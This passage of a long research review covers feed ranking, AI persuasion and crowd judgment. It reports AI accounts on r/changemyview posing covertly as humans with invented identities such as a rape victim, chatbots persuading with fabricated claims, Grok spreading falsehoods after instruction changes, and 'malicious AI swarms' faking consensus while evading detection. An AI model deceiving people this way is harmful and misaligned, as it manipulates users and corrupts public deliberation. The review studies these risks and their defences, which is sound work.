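In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth but leaves more than 96% of the gap in place. Applying the algorithm to 100 million people would not make the change in each person any larger. Such a small change would matter if many people were close to a decision that it could alter, such as whether to insult a neighbour or answer her. The experiment found no change in support for political violence, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to it.

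The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives better reasons to take the result seriously. One-off exercises, such as a conversation with an opponent, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect wears off. A platform can keep a ranking in place for years, on phones as well as desktops. People who become less polarised may also share less polarising material with others.

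Writers would also have a reason to change what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that because ranking rewards some messages, people learn what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds can't measure this, because the people writing the posts still depend on the platform's ordinary ranking.

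This effect could make a bridging feed much better or much worse than the experiments suggest. A politician might stop attacking opponents, or might add a personal story and a respectful phrase to the same attack. Perspective would probably score the edited attack higher. Platforms should try such a ranking in a whole region or country and track what people write as well as how they feel.

### Is a calmer feed a wiser one?

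Less hostility could help people reason, since someone who despises the other party has little motive to listen to its arguments. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no sign that people knew more about the news. Its survey showed them five recent headlines, some altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. Even the group that received extra news did no better. This is a crude test of knowledge and doesn't measure reasoning, so we don't know whether people weighed arguments more fairly.

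A smaller experiment suggests that increasing agreement and improving accuracy may require different rankings. In University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on the topics before and after reading feeds of three posts. Ranking posts by approval from both liberals and conservatives increased consensus in some cases. A different ranking, which favoured posts expected to improve the group's accuracy, led to more accurate judgments than random and engagement-based feeds did.

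People's beliefs became most polarised and least accurate when the feed showed posts that their own political side liked, yet participants rated these feeds as more insightful. Three posts are far fewer than people see in months of scrolling, but the result is a reason not to judge a feed by how informed its readers feel. To rank for accuracy, a designer also needs a way to know what is accurate, which is much easier for a forecast than for the question of whether a school board treated parents fairly.

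### What happens to justified anger?

The complaint about the school board, which fell from second place to fourth in the five-post feed, might be entirely justified. Perspective defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people or institutions that seem to violate the writer's ethical standards. Most protests against injustice would fit that definition, whether or not the accusation is true.

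A full score for moral outrage takes only 1/18 of a point off a post, compared with 1/8 for an insult. But Stray and colleagues found that scores for moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation were strongly correlated, and full scores on all three take off 1/6 of a point, enough to cancel a full score for reasoning. An angry writer could offset the penalty with a personal story or a careful argument. That favours people who know how to complain politely, which is the bias Carstens and Friess feared in tools that reward civility.

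Down-ranking deletes nothing, but few people scroll far enough for this to matter much. Piccardi and colleagues removed no posts, yet participants given less hostile feeds saw 91% fewer of the targeted posts than their control group. Their test is narrower than Perspective's because a post needs four of the eight features to be down-ranked, so a complaint about a missing public meeting would probably not be affected. A protester's post that rejected compromise with the other party and accused it of lying would be more likely to be down-ranked.

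Replacing posts can suppress more speech than re-ordering them. Diverse Approval replaced all the posts about political and social issues it identified in a batch, including civil ones, with posts it expected both parties to like. A movement that begins with little support from one party would have trouble appearing in such a feed. The algorithm's designers never systematically checked how well the model predicted what the two parties would like.

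Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is a reasonable aim, but neither experiment reports how its ranking affected justified protest, so nobody knows how often the classifiers demote it. A platform could find out by having people from the affected groups label a sample of the demoted posts. It could also keep the penalties for threats and insults and drop the one for moral outrage. The algorithms with and without penalties were not statistically distinguishable, so the results don't show that this change would make the feed less effective.

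### Letting users choose

These risks are greatest when one company imposes one ranking on everybody. In *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature* (Zaske, 2026), Michael Bernstein, the ten-day experiment's senior author, says its method gives researchers and "end users" control over ranking that only platforms used to have. A parent who wanted to follow the campaign against the school board could then choose a feed that kept its angry posts, while a neighbour could choose a calmer one.

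Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let people use or create such feeds on Bluesky. Bluesky runs on a shared technical standard, the AT Protocol, which other apps use too. Ranking services that aren't tied to one platform could compete, and people who disliked a service's values could switch to another and stay connected to their friends.

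Letting users choose their ranking algorithm would limit the harm that any one designer can do, but it might do little about hostility. The people who pick a bridging feed may be those who need it least. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't choose their algorithms, so the results don't show how the algorithms would affect people who did. Many users would probably never change the default, and the Copenhagen experiment suggests that some would prefer the feed that misled them. A feed can also keep affecting users after they leave it. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who tried the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and many still followed them after switching back.

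A platform that lets users decide how much anger they see must still choose a default feed. It could publish the rules for each feed and start new users on one that has passed an independent test. The school board's critics would still have reason to worry if the default hid their complaint from most parents, because who hears them depends on other people's choices.

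## What happens when AI answers and argues with the crowd directly?

A ranking algorithm chooses among arguments people have written. A chatbot can write its own, and it can keep answering a parent who believes that the measles vaccine causes autism for as long as she keeps replying. AI-written Community Notes reach the public only after human raters approve them, but usually nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

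### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that such arguments can do good comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Influential theories hold that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence was too weak and didn't address each believer's own reasons.

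In one study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories each described one theory and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then argued against that evidence over several exchanges. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

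In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton calls the study an important step forward, but he notes that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which still leaves them inclined to believe. He also thinks the needs behind their belief remained.

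The dialogues combined evidence, patience and a personal reply, so the main result doesn't show which of these mattered. Later work on political persuasion suggests that the evidence did. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports on two large studies in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots changed views mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, some of them fabricated. Tailoring mattered less, but adjusting a message to someone's age or politics is different from answering the evidence they have just offered, which any real conversation does. Several of the same researchers also found that short dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). This suggests that evidence can affect even beliefs tied to an old prejudice.

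### Debating champions against AI

People can also respond to one another's evidence, so a chatbot's advantage depends on how it compares with a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people. They first released the paper in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

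In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders had a strong reason to try hard, because the best in each of three groups could win £1,000. The 87 "selected" participants had come through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale.

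| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected participants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. The lead in the last row comes from a separate analysis in which the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points, so the bottom two rows are not strictly comparable.

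The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. So the AI may be no better than a champion at making a single point, but it can make many more of them. The rules exaggerated this advantage somewhat, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

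In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, so this was a fair test of their skills. However, few people would think hard about giving away £1.

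Most of the change in attitudes from a single conversation wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody knows whether regular conversations would sustain or increase the effect on attitudes.

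The participants were also paid volunteers arguing with strangers. A parent on the vaccine forum could leave after one message, and she might trust a school nurse she has known for years more than a debater or a chatbot.

### Persuasive claims need not be true

The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (*R*² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These figures compare group averages, and the experiments didn't vary accuracy on its own, so they can't show how much a false claim persuades.

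More worryingly, people could hardly tell when a persuader was getting things wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The method that weakened conspiracy beliefs can also strengthen them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. The 2024 dialogues brought people closer to the truth because the researchers gave the model a good goal and its claims were nearly all accurate, but talking with a model doesn't guarantee either condition.

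Hackenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary political advocacy can also mislead, so a chatbot could improve on what people would otherwise hear. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The model a person uses could therefore matter more than how carefully they listen.

### Secret accounts on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in the experiments above, had not agreed to take part in research. They ran the test on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of nearly 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta".

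*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary, reports that from November 2024 to March 2025, accounts that looked human posted AI-written replies to 1,061 opinions. For some replies, a language model used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other replies used only the post, or came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each reply, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked that it was not harmful.

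| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Based only on the post | 16.8% |
| In the community's style | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% |

These figures cover only 478 posts because users had deleted the rest. If none of the missing posts would have earned a delta, and deletions were spread evenly, the rate for personalised replies would drop to about 8%. That still exceeds the human baseline, which includes many hastily written comments. A delta also records only what someone said in a thread, and nobody checked a month later whether their opinion had changed.

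The team profiled strangers by inferring their ethnicity and politics, but this had no detectable benefit. The difference between 18.0% and 16.8% is well within the margin of error.

Some accounts also invented personal histories. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) lists an AI that posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft does not compare replies with and without such identities, so readers can't tell how much of the effect came from the invented identities.

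The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because one of the community's rules seems to discourage such accusations. The moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of the experiment. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms.

### Who had agreed to what?

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer called the work "deeply wrong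 on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that a university spokesperson then said the researchers had decided not to publish. The researchers apologised, and Reddit said it would do more to verify that users were human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

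People who posted on r/changemyview had agreed to hear counterarguments from strangers under rules that banned undisclosed AI, but they hadn't consented to be research subjects, to let a model profile them, or to weigh the experiences of people who did not exist. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so researchers must tell people about the risks even when these are low.

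The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The subject is important, because someone with worse motives could do the same thing without telling anyone. But Hackenburg and colleagues also hid which persuaders were AI, and their participants had joined a study. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to announce a period in which some unnamed accounts would be AI. That would have made people more suspicious and the results less realistic, but it would have left the choice to the community. The moderators say they would have refused, as they were entitled to do.

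Individual consent would not have resolved every ethical problem, because the experiment also affected people who never received an AI reply. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researcher Sarah Gilbert asks whether the community can still serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are talking to people. A forum where people admit to being wrong depends on that trust, and the researchers damaged it without having helped to build it.

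### "Is this true?"

On X, people tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and Grok usually replies publicly within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand count 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

*Asking Grok* examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that 77% of users had summoned it only once. Its answers typically reached small audiences. In about 18% of the requests, users asked Grok to verify something, while in 37% they asked for other information.

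Grok can reassure people who doubt a true post, but Community Notes can't, because X's rules prevent it from displaying notes that say a post is accurate. *Fact-check?*, the study of notes on accurate posts, also examined 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts true. The study also found that Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that carried a displayed note.

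It is harder to say how often Grok is right. *Fact-check?* describes the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in an earlier version with 100 posts, at 54.5% against 64.0%. Grok may therefore agree with professionals nearly as often as they agree with each other, but agreement this low also suggests that many of the posts had no obvious verdict.

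Readers often can't check Grok's reasoning. Only 30% of its answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. A Community Note with so little support would probably have trouble getting rated helpful.

Chatbot errors are most likely to matter when news is moving fast. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that people who turned to chatbots during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan encountered more falsehoods, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents similar problems with Grok a month later. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), however, describes accurate replies from Grok about Iran that cited professional fact-checkers. Indicator, a news site that tracks Community Notes, thinks Grok may be right more often than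 wrong over many posts, but in *Who gets Grokked the most* it strongly advises against relying on a single answer about breaking news.

A single change to Grok's instructions can also introduce the same error into its answers to millions of users, whereas many human fact-checkers rarely make the same mistake at the same time. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update that told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

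Grok's answers affect what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Grok may also draw people away from checking posts together. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study in which Zhou and Hou projected the earlier trend in Community Notes activity forward and compared it with the three months after Grok's launch. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Asking Grok is less work than writing a note, which could explain the drop, but something else could also have caused it.

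### Faking a crowd

Grok speaks under its own name, and the Zurich accounts each tried to persuade one person at a time. A group of covert AI accounts could instead pretend to be a large part of the crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) calls such a group a malicious AI swarm. Its members keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

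The harm comes from losing the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Suppose a reader has no idea which of two answers is right, and each stranger online is independently right 55% of the time. If ten strangers all give the same answer, the odds in its favour are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so she should be about 88% confident. If one operator runs all ten accounts and would post that answer whether or not it was true, the comments look the same to her, but their agreement is not evidence and her confidence should stay at 50%.

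Older networks of fake accounts were detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm of AI accounts could give each account its own slang, opinions and schedule, and test thousands of messages to see which work. If it also included convincing left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, they could supply the cross-party approval that Community Notes relies on, so bridging would offer less protection than it seems to.

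Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, partly because 1% of users saw 70% of its content. AI makes such campaigns cheaper and more convincing, but a swarm still has to reach people who don't already agree with its message. The Zurich experiment shows that AI accounts can fit into a community for months, but the researchers didn't test whether they can fake a consensus.

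Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences. Platforms would continuously look for unlikely patterns of coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts. People could prove that they are human without revealing their names. An international network of researchers would publish verified reports of attacks. Platforms would also stop paying for engagement from fake accounts, since those accounts can inflate the figures that determine the platforms' revenue.

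Each defence can hurt real people. If forty parents agree at the school gate to protest about the vaccine rule and all post that evening, a detector could mistake them for a swarm. Requiring proof of humanity shuts out people without identity documents, and a verified account can still be stolen. Schroeder and colleagues consider government-approved AI that answers propaganda the most dangerous option, because a government could use it to drown out critics. Looking for fake accounts rather than false opinions means nobody has to judge what is true, but it doesn't help when a crowd of real people is wrong.

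### When does giving reasons become manipulation?

The same chatbot can correct a conspiracy theory or spread one, so the technique alone can't separate honest persuasion from manipulation. Checking whether its statements are true isn't enough either. That would rule out the invented rape victim, but a chatbot can mislead with true statements by leaving out everything on the other side. People can also say false things without manipulating anyone, as when a father repeats a rumour he believes.

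Disclosing that an AI wrote a message matters more when the message is personal testimony than when it is an argument. The argument that higher pay for physics teachers would cause resentment is as good or bad whoever makes it, but "This happened to me" is evidence only if a real person had the experience. Disclosure therefore protects people from false testimony, but it may not make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

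Consent lets people decide whether the exchange happens. Someone who tags Grok has asked for an answer, and someone who posts on r/changemyview has asked for an argument, though not from an AI with a made-up biography. But that consent doesn't cover being misled. The participants who argued with Hackenburg's models had consented, and they still couldn't tell which claims were wrong.

The chance to answer back makes up for some of these gaps, because a person who can question a claim may discover that it is false or one-sided. But this only works if people have a real chance to check what the AI says. The unconstrained AI made nearly six checkable claims per reply, and few people could look up that many before the next reply. In a private chat, nobody else is there to notice a mistake either.

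A useful test is whether a message would still persuade someone who had time to check it and knew who sent it, how the sender chose it and what it left out. Koralus similarly suggests that a sound judgment survives further questions. The conspiracy dialogues would probably pass this test for most participants, since the claims were accurate and the effect lasted two months. The invented survivor's story would fail once the reader learned it was made up. Grok's unsourced verdicts are harder to judge, because many are right but give the reader little to examine.

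Applying the test still takes judgment, since every speaker leaves something out and nobody has time to check everything, but designers can use it. An assistant on the vaccine forum could identify itself, make one or two sourced claims at a time, and reply in the public thread, where a nurse could correct it and the father could say it had misunderstood his question.

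## Does AI help make the crowd think alike?

A chatbot that identifies itself and cites good sources can still harm a crowd's judgment if everyone consults it. Its mistakes then appear in many people's answers, and averaging can't remove a mistake that people share. Researchers use the term "homogenisation" for the narrowing of a group's range of views, arguments or wording. For numerical guesses, a simple formula shows how much it reduces the crowd's accuracy.

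### Better guessers, worse crowd

The formula is known as the diversity prediction theorem, and the social scientist Scott Page made it popular. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses:

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*g*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*g*ᵢ − *c*)²

Here *t* is the truth, *g*ᵢ is one person's guess and *c* is the average guess. The result follows from writing each person's error as (*g*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − *t*), then squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross terms vanish because the differences between the guesses and their average add up to zero.

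Suppose three people guess a number whose true value is 100, first alone and then after consulting the same assistant. Every error in the table is squared.

| | Guesses | Average guess | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80, 100, 135 | 105 | 541.7 | 516.7 | 25 |
| With the assistant | 90, 92, 88 | 90 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |

The individuals become much more accurate on average, yet the crowd's error rises from 5 to 10. This happens because the assistant reduces the average squared error of the individuals by 439 but reduces the variance of their estimates by 514. None of the three would notice, since two of them are closer to the truth than before.

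The theorem doesn't imply that more variety always makes a crowd more accurate. Adding a guess of 300 to the first three would raise the variance, but the crowd would then miss by about 54. If the assistant had moved everyone's guess to between 98 and 102, both the individuals and the crowd would have been more accurate.

People can make one another think alike without AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise each answer over five rounds. Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw neither. Those who saw other people's answers converged, but the crowd's error did not shrink. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers, which would mislead an outsider who consulted the group. In the example above,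 it falls outside the range. People also grew more confident as they converged, without becoming more accurate.

Later work makes the lesson less general. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how concentrated it is in a few people and how the first guesses are distributed. An assistant that everybody consults concentrates influence about as much as possible, but that alone doesn't determine whether it will help or hurt.

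### What shared assistants do to people's ideas

Most experiments on AI and homogenisation use creative tasks, which have no correct answer. The standard finding is that AI-generated ideas made individual stories seem more creative but made different writers' stories more alike (Doshi and Hauser, cited in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026).

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested which kinds of AI assistance make people's ideas more alike. They asked people to write very short stories or to explain odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. One person blamed an artist erasing an illusion, another a huge cloud, and a third aliens stealing energy. Three sample answers from the language model Qwen3 all involved some form of dark matter moving across the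 galaxy.

For each task, the researchers collected 50 answers under each of 11 ways of dividing the work. They used a program to turn every answer into a list of numbers, then measured diversity as the average distance between answers. Copying the AI's answer gave the largest gain in quality and the largest loss of diversity. When a person and one AI model shared the drafting and finishing, the answers were more varied than copied ones but less varied than unaided ones. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones and the stories were slightly less varied.

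Diversity also depends on how many people use the AI. If a share *x* of them do, the average distance between two random answers is

(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*

where *H* is the average distance between two unaided answers, *A* between two assisted ones, and *M* between one of each. Take invented values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Diversity is 0.6 when nobody uses the AI, rises to 0.625 when a quarter of people do, and drops to 0.4 when everyone does. A few assisted answers add something new to the pool, while many repeat one another. Nguyen and colleagues found several curves that peaked in the middle like this when the AI drew on several models and personas. They produced the curves by mixing answers from separate groups, though, and never watched people choose whether to use the AI.

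*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to public argument. Each of the 247 participants wrote an argumentative and a creative essay, with no AI, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both at once. When both assistants helped with an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. Using either one assistant or two improved the essays. The average similarity between ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

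One assistant narrowed people's ideas and two did not, but the differences are tiny, and the gap between one assistant and two could be chance (*p* = 0.065). The two assistants also used different models and had different roles, so the experiment can't show whether the number of assistants, the models or the roles mattered. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

Some studies found that AI did not narrow the range of ideas, or even widened it. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with over 800 participants. Those who saw many ideas from ChatGPT before brainstorming produced a more varied set of ideas, though not more creative ones. ArgumentBot also broadened the range of arguments in group chats. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes AI agents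 as methodologically diverse, though "interpretively vulnerable", even when they carry out whole research projects themselves.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An AI that gives people material to work with can widen a group's range of ideas, especially if it raises points they have missed, whereas an AI that writes the final text pulls everyone towards its own habits. But few of these studies concern political opinions, and similarity isn't always bad. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) argues that diversity should be judged by what the task needs. If a chatbot convinced every parent on the vaccine forum that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, their views would become more alike and more accurate. A similarity score would rise in the same way if the forum lost a good objection.

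### Can language models disagree with one another?

If people leave more of the arguing to AI, the range of views will depend on the range the models produce. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The runs cover 11 set-ups, two of which mixed models from different companies. Each agent filled in a survey twice. In a third of the runs, which served as controls, the agents had no discussion between surveys. In the others, they discussed the topic for two rounds, with either a bare instruction to deliberate or a longer one to give reasons, engage with others and avoid premature consensus.

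The first of Flechtner's three measures was the quality of the agents' discussion. The agents averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in the EuroPolis discussions.

The second measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, assesses whether a group's members share an understanding of how reasons bear on policies, even if they want different policies. Participants rate statements about the topic and rank the policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. Two parents whose ratings correlate at 0.8 but whose rankings correlate at only 0.2 score −0.2, because their shared reasons don't explain their different choices. Two parents who agree little on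 the statements or the policies, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.1, score 0.8.

The index rose by about 0.099 in the human assemblies and by about 0.029 among the AI agents with the longer instruction, though the confidence interval for the agents includes zero. These agents did best on a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on contested ones such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

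The third measure, the average distance between group members' survey answers, started at 18.8 for people and 6.5 for the AI agents. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5. During deliberation, people moved closer together, while the AI agents moved slightly apart.

Flechtner then ran a pilot of 60 discussions in which he gave each agent a persona based on the views of real assembly members. Starting diversity jumped to 27.7, higher than among people, but the reasoning index still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations without agreeing more about policy. In the human assemblies, agreement about policy rose more. He concludes that language models neither bring diverse perspectives to a discussion nor integrate those they are given.

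The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less certain because the persona instructions told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the discussion and in both surveys. An agent that kept its policy ranking may simply have been following instructions. Citizens' assemblies also normally involve expert testimony and much longer discussion than two rounds of text. The models date from around the end of 2025, so newer ones might do better.

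No people took part in the AI discussions, so none of this shows that AI makes human groups reason worse. Flechtner would still allow AI to summarise, translate or prompt people to reflect, as long as people do the deliberating. He objects to treating a model's contribution as if it came from another participant with its own view.

### When an AI speaks for someone who isn't there

Habermolt, a public website, does something close to what Flechtner objects to, though each AI agent on it is supposed to express a real person's views. Low, Duys and colleagues built it to see what happens when AI represents people in deliberation (*HABERMOLT*, 2026). Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks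 the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site then picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. Users can change anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them.

Agents that speak for people in online debates are a hard case because those people often wouldn't take part otherwise. A nurse on night shifts can't follow a 300-comment thread about vaccines, but she could spend ten minutes telling an agent what she thinks. If the agent reports her views faithfully, the debate will include them.

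Early evidence on faithfulness is discouraging. The average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747). A longer user profile did not make an opinion more distinctive.

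Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who completed one may have had unusually definite views, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But the users' views don't easily explain the repeated opening phrase. The model seems to produce a default opinion when it lacks information about a person. On the vaccine forum, an agent told only that the father had a daughter on the swimming team might write that parents want safety and fairness, and leave out her bad reaction to an earlier injection, which is the one thing he needed to tell the board.

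The site relies on users to catch such mistakes, and they rarely do. Of 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the figures don't show how many were and how many never looked. Correcting an agent's memory also doesn't change what the agent has already said in other debates, so the most active agents leave the most mistakes behind.

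Agents that agree because they share a model's defaults are like the accounts in a swarm. They add little evidence, but the site counts each one as a participant. Until an agent has been shown to represent its user's view on the topic accurately, it would be safer for it to ask the user before speaking, or to abstain. This would reduce the site's scale, which is the main reason for having agents.

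### A thinner shared record

AI can also narrow the crowd's thinking by changing what people post for others to read. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, nobody else corrects the answer or finds it later.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The quality of posts did not change noticeably, and experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, so ChatGPT was not just replacing beginners' repeated questions.

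*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, mostly among newer users. It found no decline in Reddit's communities for programmers, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. If that explanation is right, communities such as r/changemyview may lose less activity than sites that only supply information, as long as their members still trust that they are talking to people.

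Wikipedia has the opposite problem, too much AI text. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after volunteer editors protested. That August, editors of the English edition agreed to let administrators quickly delete articles with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation.

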